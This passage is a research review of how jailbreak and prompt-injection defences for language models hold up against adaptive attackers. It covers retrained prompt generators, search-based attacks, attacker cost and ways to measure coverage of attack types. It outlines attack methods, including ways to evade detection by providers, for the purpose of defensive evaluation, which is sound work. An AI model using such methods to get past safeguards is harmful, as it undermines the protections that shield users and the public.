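After training a model, a defender can test it on new prompts from the generator that supplied the training prompts. An attacker may instead retrain that generator against the finished defence, or switch to an unrelated generator. A low attack success rate (ASR) on the defender's new prompts doesn't rule out a high one after either change.

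Suppose a generator writes questions for the detective-novel chatbot. Of these, 90% ask who killed the colonel, 9.9% ask whom the inspector arrested, and 0.1% ask about the colonel's will. After training on them, the chatbot declines every question of the first two kinds. The training included too few questions about the will for it to learn to decline those, and half of them still get it to name the murderer. An attacker then retrains the generator on the chatbot's replies, after which most of the generated questions are about the will.

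| | Murder | Arrest | Will | Success per question (α) | Success within ten questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draws | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| After retraining | 20% | 20% | 60% | 30% | 97% |

The chatbot is the same in both rows, but questions about the will are now 600 times as common as in training. The coverage bound, W·R_train + u, is therefore 600 × 0.05% = 30%, exactly the rate the attacker reaches.

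An unrelated generator might ask the chatbot to write a prison scene for the sequel. If the original generator never writes such requests, u is 1 and the bound allows any success rate. The test on fresh draws then gives no evidence of how often the chatbot would decline them.

The generator also can't learn from retraining unless some attacks succeed or the judge gives credit for near misses. Here the attacker must send about 2,000 questions, on average, before one works.

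### Twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences. For most of these, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team chose the attacks they expected to work best against each defence, from reinforcement learning, evolutionary search, gradient search and human attackers. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

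Two of the twelve defences were mainly for jailbreaks. Attacks on circuit breakers had an ASR of 100% on HarmBench, and attacks on RPO, which adds an optimised instruction to the prompt, had 98%. The other ten defences were for prompt injection. Meta SecAlign, a model fine-tuned to ignore injected instructions, had a reported ASR of 2% on a fixed set of attacks, but the new search reached 96%. StruQ failed in every case tested. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they did not just exploit scoring errors.

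The next table compares one fixed attack with the evolutionary search, which could use up to 800 queries on each of 80 prompt-injection tasks. Spotlighting marks off untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text, and MELON runs the model twice and compares its actions. The other four defences are filters. The median number of queries includes only the tasks on which the search succeeded.

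| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Search | Median queries | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | Search | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 0% | 69% | 38 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 0% | 81% | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 0% | 75% | 45 |
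| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 0% | 56% | 76 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 0% | 71% | 110 |

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked even without a defence, so it could not have shown whether any defence helped. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the two prompting defences add no robustness, which fits the Gemini results. But on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the search's ASR from 75% to 47%, though results vary a good deal between runs.

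One of the reinforcement-learning attacks followed the pattern in the chatbot example. Nearly all of the attacker's early prompts failed against Data Sentinel, which checks whether a text can distract a second model from a secret task. Then a few partly worked, and training quickly built on them. A test that used only the early prompts would have made the defence look strong.

People did even better than the search. More than 500 competed for $20,000 in prizes, and at least one of them succeeded in each of the 29 test cases that both people and the search attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of those cases.

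### Better prompts or more attempts?

An adaptive attacker usually gets more attempts than a fixed test allows, and more attempts raise the ASR even if the attacker learns nothing. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tries to separate the effect of extra attempts from the effect of learning. On two small open models, it tests three defences that don't change the weights: Spotlighting, a reminder to refuse harmful requests, and a layered defence that combines both and then has the model review its own answer in a fresh context.

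They ran each of 300 HarmBench requests once as written, then gave an attacker model ten attempts at each.

| Defence | Qwen2.5 7B: one fixed prompt | Ten attempts | Llama 3.1 8B: one fixed prompt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

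On Llama, the fixed prompts show no clear difference between the reminder and Spotlighting, but with ten attempts Spotlighting fails almost twice as often.

The researchers repeated the attack on Qwen for 100 of the requests, but hid the model's replies and told the attacker only that each attempt had failed. The attack still succeeded on 70 requests against the undefended model and 41 against the layered defence, compared with 72 and 48 when the replies were visible. These differences could be due to chance. Most of the increase over a fixed prompt on this model therefore came from repeated attempts. Nasr and colleagues ran no such control, so extra attempts may also account for part of the increase in their results.

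### A diffusion generator retrained against each defence

A fairer test of retraining compares the original and retrained generators over the same number of attempts. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, by Limbach and colleagues, makes this comparison using a method called Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO). IHO starts from a diffusion language model and collects pairs of prompts, one that drew a harmful answer and one that did not. Preference learning then makes prompts like the successful one more probable, and the cycle repeats with new samples. The attacker only needs to see the target's answers.

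The defences were circuit breakers, latent adversarial training (LAT), continuous adversarial training (CAT) and the PolyGuard filter. They did not include Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), which trains on diffusion-sampled prompts, and Hu and colleagues did not test DAT against a retrained generator either.

Limbach and colleagues trained IHO on 60 JailbreakBench requests and held out the other 40. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) with 512 attempts per request and a strict threshold of 0.8 for the judge's score.

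| Target | Original generator, training requests | IHO, training requests | Original generator, held-out requests | IHO, held-out requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 32% | 62% | 25% | 72% |
| Circuit breakers with PolyGuard | 13% | 35% | 20% | 57% |
| LAT | 17% | 55% | 23% | 45% |
| CAT | 12% | 57% | 23% | 53% |

Retraining the generator raised the attack success rate (ASR) by a factor of about two or more, and the gain carried over to requests outside its training data. At the usual threshold of 0.5, IHO succeeded on every request against all four targets.

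StrongREJECT both supplied the training signal and scored the results, so IHO may have learned to exploit its mistakes. When HarmBench's judge scored the held-out requests instead, attack success rose from 33% to 53% for LAT and from 28% to 53% for CAT, close to the original gains. For circuit breakers, it rose only from 50% to 60%, or four more requests out of 40, so most of the original gain there may be specific to StrongREJECT. Estimates corrected with human labels also fell most for circuit breakers, though IHO still scored higher than the original generator.

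Limbach and colleagues found a similar result when they used IHO to train the attacker model from PAIR. The attack success rate rose on every target except circuit breakers, where it fell even though the average harm score increased. They suspect the attacker had learned to make milder requests, which more often produced slightly harmful answers.

IHO also transferred to models it had not trained against, but mainly between models of similar robustness. Generators trained on weakly defended models did poorly against robust ones. But on GLM-5.3-Flash, where the original generator's ASR was 27.5%, a generator trained against GLM reached 85% with the same number of attempts, and one trained only against Qwen2.5 32B reached 92.5%. Limbach and colleagues suggest that the generator had more successes to learn from because Qwen is easier to break. Training on an easier model can therefore make up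 for the shortage of early successes.

### A defence that withstood retraining

Attackers retrained against a finished defence do not always succeed. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against each of five defended reasoning models. The same kind of attacker reached an attack success rate of almost 100% on the undefended versions. When the defence was activation consistency training (ACT), the success rate for jailbreaks was near zero on three of the five models.

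ACT uses about 100 pairs of prompts per model, each a plain harmful request and a disguised version that had worked as an attack. It trains the model to have the same internal activations just before the answer for both prompts. The model then represents a disguised request like a plain one, which it already tends to refuse. This may carry over to new disguises better than training the model to refuse each old one.

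The result depends on one type of attacker. A reinforcement learner that has no early successes can fail against a defence that another generator would break. ACT was also weaker against prompt injection, where the retrained attacker still had an attack success rate of 37.0% on GPT-OSS-20B. The rate was 57.4% against a related defence that trains on answers instead of activations, although that defence had done better than ACT on fixed attacks. As in Bayoumi and colleagues' test, a defender who relied on the fixed attacks would have chosen the weaker defence.

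### Old attacks on new models

Developers often test a new model with attacks that worked on an earlier one. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) compared this with searching for new attacks, using four generations of Google's open Gemma models. Mitra ran an evolutionary search three times on each generation, building a varied archive of attacks each time, and then replayed every archive on the other generations. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of stored prompts that succeed.

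| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New search: not refused | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |
| New search: not refused and harmful (ASR) | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Plain requests (ASR) | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

The paper's first version presented the top row as the attack success rate. Mitra corrected this in November 2026 because many answers were neither refusals nor harmful. Gemma 3 is the most vulnerable generation by either measure, and was more vulnerable than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in every run. But three runs per model are too few for statistical significance, and a larger judge confirmed only 34 of 46 answers that the original judge had called harmful.

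Replayed attacks succeeded only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. On Gemma 4, attacks made for Gemma 3 succeeded 2.4% of the time, while attacks from a new search succeeded 12.3% of the time. A developer who only replayed the old attacks would therefore have underestimated Gemma 4's vulnerability about fivefold.

The low replay rates show mainly that each attack was specific to the model it was made for. They don't establish that Google had fixed the old weaknesses, because attacks made for later generations also rarely worked on Gemma 1, which nobody could have patched against them.

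Other attacks transfer better between models. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) took 40 conversations that had worked on an open model and replayed them unchanged on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5 gave seriously harmful answers in 28 of them (70%), but Claude Opus 4.7 did so in only 7 (17.5%).

### What adaptation costs the attacker

A defender can reply that a defence need not stop every attack to be useful, because adapting takes effort. Let F be the cost of retraining a generator, c the cost of one attempt and n the number of harmful answers the attacker wants. If attempts are independent, the average cost per harmful answer is

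F/n + c/α.

In the chatbot example, α is 0.05% without retraining, so each success takes about 2,000 questions. Retraining cuts this to between three and four. If retraining itself takes 20,000 questions, it is worthwhile only for an attacker who wants more than about ten answers. The defence might therefore deter an attacker who wants a single answer, but not one who plans to attack many times.

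IHO's training appears to have used 15,360 answers from the target in each of six cycles, or about 92,000 in total. The trained generator needed 11 samples per request to reach an expected ASR of 30%, while the original needed 252. At that rate, the samples saved would match those used in training after about 380 requests. An attacker can avoid most of the training queries to the target by training against another model, as the GLM result shows, or by using a generator someone else trained.

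Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that many defences add little to the number of queries an attacker needs. Across the four models they tested, adding a defence raised the median for a successful attack by at most a factor of 3.6. This median excludes attacks that had not succeeded after 800 queries, so it understates the effect of the better defences. With PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, the search failed on 29% of tasks.

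Some models resist adaptive attacks much longer than others. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), a study of unwanted tool calls by AI agents, reports that an adaptive search defeated GPT-4.1-mini's strongest prompt defence within 50 queries but never succeeded in 900 queries against Claude Sonnet 5. Different models wrote the attacks in the two tests, so the comparison isn't exact. Even if the 900 queries had been independent, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.3%.

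Large numbers of queries may also attract attention. OpenAI suspended Limbach and colleagues' account, which shows that a provider can notice such activity, but not how often it does. Attackers who train their generator elsewhere send the provider fewer queries, and no provider sees the queries when attackers run an open model on their own computers.

A provider that notices an attack can retrain the model on it. The DAT results show that this can protect against further prompts from the same generator, and *Active Attacks* uses rounds of retuning to find more varied prompts. But in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), training on one adaptive attacker's prompts lowered the ASR for prompts of that kind but gave no extra protection against other strategies. The attacker had settled on two templates, so the model saw little else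 in training.

A filter on answers can catch a harmful answer however the attacker obtained it. In Bayoumi and colleagues' fixed test on Qwen, reviewing answers lowered the ASR from 18.3% to 9.7%. PolyGuard, which checks both prompts and answers, also lowered IHO's ASR on circuit breakers, even though IHO had trained against the two defences together.

The full layered defence increased the refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. The answer review caused only 16 of the 49 false refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama. The changes to the prompt caused the rest, so a provider might keep much of the protection while refusing fewer harmless prompts by relying more on the answer review.

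## How can anyone tell whether training prompts cover the possible attacks?

A defender who trains on sampled prompts needs to know which kinds of prompt the training set lacks. Nobody can list every possible attack, so researchers usually measure how varied the prompts are as a proxy for coverage, but very different prompts can all be requests for the same thing.

### Distance between wordings and distance between harms

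*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) describes the two usual measures of how diverse a set of prompts is. Self-BLEU counts the short runs of words that a prompt shares with other prompts. For embedding distance, a model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and prompts with similar meanings should get similar lists. The cosine distance between two lists is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Both measures are still in use. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), for example, reports a word-overlap score as its main measure of diversity and also reports embedding distances.

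Yun and colleagues found that prompts could be far apart by embedding distance but fall into the same category of harm. One of their attackers, trained with PPO, earned a bonus for prompts with unusual embeddings. Its prompts scored fairly well on embedding distance, but all the examples printed in the paper concern attacks on computer networks. Yun and colleagues therefore proposed categorical distance, which is 0 for two prompts in the same category of harm and 1 for two prompts in different categories.

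Suppose the publisher of the detective novels wants its chatbot to keep two kinds of secret, the endings of published books and the plots of unpublished ones. One secret of the second kind is that the colonel's widow dies in the sequel.

| | Prompt | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| A | Who killed the colonel? | Ending |
| B | Write a limerick about the servant arrested on the last page. | Ending |
| C | My book club meets tonight and I only got halfway. Whom should I blame? | Ending |
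| D | Who killed the colonel's widow? | Unpublished plot |

Suppose one attacker writes prompts A, B and C, and another writes A and D. An embedding model might place the first attacker's prompts an average of 0.7 apart, and the second's only 0.1 apart because they share most of their words. The first attacker is therefore far more varied by embedding distance. But the first attacker scores 0 by categorical distance because all three prompts belong to the same category, while the second scores 1 because A and D belong to different categories.

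Neither score is enough for the defender. A chatbot trained on A, B and C has learned nothing about protecting the sequel, while one trained on A and D may still name the murderer in a limerick. Categorical distance does not detect new wordings within a category, such as a harmful request put in the past tense, and these defeat many defences.

Averages also hide missing categories. The average categorical distance is the chance that two randomly chosen prompts belong to different categories, which ecologists call the Gini–Simpson index. *ASPIRE* (2026), a system for testing AI agents, uses this index but notes that it depends mainly on the most common categories and changes little with rare ones. With 14 categories, an attacker that spreads its prompts evenly over all of them scores 0.93, and one that spreads them evenly over only seven still scores 0.86. *ASPIRE* therefore also reports normalised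 entropy, which falls from 1 to 0.74 in the same example.

The labels can be wrong too. Yun and colleagues report that their attacker with retuning rounds found prompts in 6 of 11 categories, as labelled by their judge, Llama Guard. The example they print for one of those six categories is the harmless question about treating tetanus. If a category contains only false alarms, counting it makes coverage look wider than it is.

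### Sorting prompts by technique

Researchers can also sort prompts by how they work instead of what they ask for. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) does this for prompt injection, using a taxonomy of 34 techniques in six classes. It counts a technique as covered if at least one successful injection uses it. An attacker can inflate embedding distance by changing capitals or adding an irrelevant opening without adding a technique.

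By this measure, the attacker that succeeds most often is less varied than a weaker one. Climbing the Hill, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, succeeded in 84% of test scenarios on Qwen3.6-35B. Its successful attacks covered 21 techniques, and over 99% of those attacks included a claim of authority. AutoPI prompts a language model for an injection of each listed type and revises the ones that fail. With the same compute, it succeeded in 43% of scenarios but covered 31 techniques.

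The number of techniques found tends to rise with the number of successes, so a fair comparison needs the same number of successes from each attacker. With 98 successes each, AutoPI covered an average of 22.9 techniques and Climbing the Hill covered 16.5. With only eight each, Climbing the Hill covered more, because each AutoPI injection combines fewer techniques. The scoring favors AutoPI, which writes its injections from the same taxonomy used to score them. To limit this advantage, Damianakis and Psounis had another model label each injection without being told which attacker wrote it. They also compared embedding distances, where AutoPI led only in the scenarios that a standard injection had not already broken.

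Defences can also rank differently when they are compared by how many distinct vulnerabilities they remove instead of by how much they lower the attack success rate (ASR). Damianakis and Psounis cite results from *ASPIRE* in which PIGuard lowered the ASR more than MELON or Spotlighting did, but removed only 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities, against 18.8% for MELON. None of the three reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

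### Policies in place of examples

Most of these measures describe a set of prompts after an attacker has written it. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, a different group from the one behind Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), change the task that the attacker receives. Benchmarks such as HarmBench supply a fixed list of harmful requests, which a target can learn to refuse without becoming safer in general. *Jailbreak-Zero* instead gives the attacker the text of a safety policy, such as the definition of privacy violations, and counts any answer that breaks the policy. It uses the 14 policies of Llama Guard and scores the attacker on three measures:

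- **Coverage** is the share of policies for which more than 10% of generated prompts are successful and distinct. A prompt is distinct if its overlap in word pairs with every earlier success is below one third.
- **Diversity** is the average number of topics per policy among up to 1,000 successful prompts. An algorithm groups prompts with similar embeddings, and any prompt that fits no group counts as a topic of its own.
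- **Fidelity** compares the prompts with those of real users. It divides the perplexity of real prompts by that of the generated ones, using a small language model trained on user conversations. If the perplexities are 20 and 40, fidelity is 0.5.

Coverage in this sense depends on both the attacker and the target, and it falls when the target becomes safer. It doesn't measure how much of the space of possible attacks a training set represents. Under the 10% threshold, a policy with a 9% success rate also counts the same as one with none. Fidelity is also limited, because a generator that wrote only bland, predictable sentences could score above 1 without resembling the range of things users ask.

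The attacker, Gemma 3 27B, wrote 20,000 prompts per policy. A prompt counted as successful only if the judge flagged all five of the target's answers. The researchers then fine-tuned the attacker on its own successful prompts against Llama 3.1 8B. For some versions, they first removed near-duplicates or added examples that favoured natural wording.

| Attacker | Policies covered (of 14) | Average ASR per prompt | Topics | Fidelity |
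|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 9 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Fine-tuned on successes | 13 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Near-duplicates removed | 12 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Natural wording favoured | 12 | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
| Both changes | 12 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Fine-tuning on successes alone improved coverage but worsened the other two measures. Removing near-duplicates almost doubled the number of topics but lowered the success rate, and favouring natural wording raised fidelity but left fewer topics. The version with both changes beat the original attacker on every measure, so the trade-offs hold among well-tuned attackers but not for every improvement.

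Training the attacker on the nine policies it already covered also raised its success rate on the five new ones. With more than 3,000 examples per policy, however, its performance on the new policies declined, which suggests that it had become too specialised.

Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand. The number of topics depends heavily on how similar two prompts must be to count as the same topic, although the version trained without near-duplicates stayed ahead at every setting they tried. The judge is another source of error. People confirmed 118 of the 140 prompts it counted as successful (84%), even though one harmful answer out of five was enough to confirm a prompt.

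The researchers then tuned a target model to refuse the successful prompts and attacked it again, for two rounds. They kept one attacker fixed and trained the other on new prompts that succeeded against the retuned target.

| Rounds of target tuning | Unchanged attacker | Retrained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.1% | 48.4% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 42.1% |
| 2 | 13.7% | 39.4% |

The unchanged attacker's success rate fell by about a third, and the retrained attacker's by about a fifth. The result for the unchanged attacker is more surprising, because the target had trained on prompts from the same source. Tuning worked far better against the refitted GFlowNet in Lee and colleagues' cross-test, perhaps because a sample of its prompts represented the rest better. The *Jailbreak-Zero* results for these rounds don't include over-refusal or any attacker from outside the study.

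### Estimating the share of unseen kinds

A defender who can sort prompts into kinds can estimate how much of a generator's output a sample has missed. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of draws. If a defender draws 1,024 prompts, as in several of the cross-tests, and 120 kinds appear only once, the chance that the next prompt belongs to an unseen kind is about 120/1,024, or 12%.

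To see why this works, take a kind that the generator writes with probability p. The chance that N draws all miss it is (1 − p)^N, so the expected probability of all the missed kinds together is

Σ p(1 − p)^N.

The chance that the kind appears exactly once in N draws is N·p(1 − p)^(N−1). Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by N gives

Σ p(1 − p)^(N−1),

which is the expected unseen probability after N − 1 draws. *Forking* (2026) uses the same identity to study which continuations of a text are missing from a language model's training data. The difference of one draw hardly matters when N is large.

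A single sample can still be misleading. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an error bound that holds for any distribution if the draws are independent. At 95% confidence, the error is at most 16 percentage points for 1,024 draws, so the true figure in the example could be as high as 28%. For 100,000 draws, the limit is 1.6 points. The usual error is probably smaller, because the bound must cover even the least favourable distribution.

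With an unseen share of 12%, an attacker who draws 50 prompts is almost certain to get at least one of an unseen kind. Whether such a prompt works depends on how well the training generalises.

Like the coverage bound, the estimate depends on how the defender defines a kind. If every distinct string counts as its own kind, the estimate is close to 100%. If the kinds are Llama Guard's 14 policies, perhaps none appears exactly once, which would make the estimate zero. Kinds are useful only if a defence generalises within them, which the defender could check by training on some prompts of a kind and testing on the rest.

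The estimate also applies only to the generator that supplied the draws. If an attacker has collapsed onto one prompt, no kind of prompt appears exactly once in its draws, so the estimate is that nothing is missing. This is correct for that attacker, but it doesn't apply to any other, or to the same attacker after retraining. The defender should also count kinds before selecting or deduplicating prompts, because the prompts that remain no longer represent what the generator produces.

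For a different generator, the defender can measure the uncovered share u in the coverage bound directly, by drawing prompts from that generator and counting how many belong to kinds absent from training. If 400 of 1,000 do, u is about 40%.

### Holding out whole generators

A stronger test measures what the defence does with such prompts. The defender trains on prompts from some generators and keeps others out of both the training and the choice of settings. The held-out generators should differ from the training ones in three ways:

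- **Base model.** Attackers built on the same language model start with the same habits of wording.
- **Reward.** Attackers trained with the same judge learn to exploit the same mistakes.
- **Method.** A diffusion model that works back from answers may find prompts that a reinforcement learner never tries, and the reverse.

Each held-out generator must also succeed often against the undefended target. Repeating the test with the training and held-out generators swapped would show whether the result depends on which generators the defender held out. Some test requests should come from categories of harm absent from training.

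Reporting the ASR at several budgets needs only one large set of draws. Suppose the tester stores M attempts at a request, of which k succeed. The chance that a random selection of N attempts contains at least one success is

1 − C(M − k, N)/C(M, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If 5 of 1,000 attempts succeed, the chance is 0.5% for one attempt, 41% for 100 and 100% for all 1,000. Averaging over requests gives the ASR. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) uses this formula but warns that it fails if the stored attempts are copies of one another. That happened in one of its own tests, where neither the prompt nor the target's choice of words varied. Each stored answer was genuine, so reading them did not reveal the problem.

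The tester should also vary the settings of each generator. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran PAIR on Mistral-7B with three different sets of instructions for its attacker model. The best set succeeded on 69% of requests, and the three together succeeded on 88%. They take this as evidence that different settings expose different weaknesses, but using all three also triples the number of attempts. If each set's success on a request had been independent of the others', the three together would have succeeded on 93%, so the extra attempts alone could explain the whole gain. Running the best set three times would have been a useful control.

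The same report should also include over-refusal, measured both on a standard set such as XSTest and on harmless prompts about the same subjects as the attacks. The next table compares five studies with this design.

| Study | Source of training prompts | Attacks held out of training | Budget | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Each of six attackers in turn | The other five, mostly built on GPT-2 | Single prompts | Not tested |
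| Yun and colleagues | Each of six attackers in turn | The other five, all built on Qwen2.5-1.5B | Single prompts | Not tested |
| Markasserithodi and colleagues | One learned attacker | Five methods, none with a trained attacker | One per attack | Tested |
| Hu and colleagues (DAT) | One diffusion model | GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N | One per attack | Tested |
| Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | None | Single prompts | Not reported |

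The two studies that hold out learned generators chose ones closely related to those used in training. Neither of the two studies that measure over-refusal holds out a learned generator. Kwon and colleagues used a better test, holding out Jailbreak-R1 and Rainbow Teaming, but they reported success only for single prompts. Limbach and colleagues made many attempts with several unrelated generators, but none of the defences they tested had been trained on prompts from a learned generator.

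Yun and colleagues also trained one attacker from Llama 3.2 3B and another with a different judge, HarmAug-Guard. They report how often these attackers succeeded and how varied their prompts were, but not how well the tuned targets resisted them. Including that result would have made for a stronger test.

### Does coverage need a named distribution?

To measure what share of possible attacks the training prompts cover, someone must first decide how much each attack counts. Weighting all strings equally doesn't work, because there are infinitely many, and even among strings of 50 tokens, nearly all are gibberish that no attacker would send. Weighting each kind of attack equally lets whoever lists the kinds set the weights, because splitting one technique into ten gives it ten times the weight.

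Maple and colleagues encountered this problem with an attack that has 36 combinations of settings. On Mistral-7B, the best combination had an ASR of 81%, while the average over all 36 was 16%. Adding useless combinations would lower the average without making the attack weaker. They therefore ask researchers to state the distribution over settings used to compute any average.

A worst-case measure doesn't need the weights because it uses only the highest failure rate. If that rate is taken over all prompts, it doesn't depend on a distribution, but no sample of prompts can show that it is low. The highest rate across kinds of prompt can be estimated, but it still depends on a list of kinds and a way of generating prompts within each.

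Suppose one version of the detective-novel chatbot fails on 1% of questions of every kind. Another fails on every request for a limerick but on nothing else, and those requests make up 0.1% of questions. The second version fails a tenth as often overall, but by the worst-case measure it has no protection, because there is one kind of question on which it always fails.

The argument for the worst-case measure is that attackers choose their prompts, so the limerick trick won't stay rare once someone posts it online. Damianakis and Psounis add that testing only some techniques can overstate worst-case robustness but never understate it, since the test may omit the weakest technique. They cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker concentrated on one technique. Testers also can't reliably find the weakest point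 by looking at which techniques attackers use most. In a human red-teaming challenge described in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), 51% of conversations used impersonation or fiction, but a different family of attacks had the highest success rate.

One reason to weight prompts by frequency is that training resources are limited. Hu and colleagues argue that a defender with few resources should concentrate on prompts that are likely to occur and to produce harm, rather than on extremely unlikely ones. Frequency weights are also necessary for estimating how many harmful answers a product will give. The January 2026 version of *Jailbreak-Zero* recommends fidelity for this estimate, coverage for finding risks and diversity for collecting training prompts.

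Worst-case results are also noisier. Suppose a defence fails on 5% of prompts of each of 34 kinds, and a tester tries 20 prompts of each kind. There is a 42% chance that the defence will fail on 20% or more of the tested prompts of at least one kind. The tester should therefore draw new prompts of the kind with the highest failure rate before concluding that the defence is weak against it.

Which measure is better depends partly on the harm. Frequency weights suit harms such as insults or bad advice, where the total number of harmful answers matters most. The worst case is a better measure for instructions that could help someone kill many people, because even one success may be too many. If a study publishes the failure rate and number of prompts for each kind of attack, readers can calculate either measure and change the weights when attackers change their habits.
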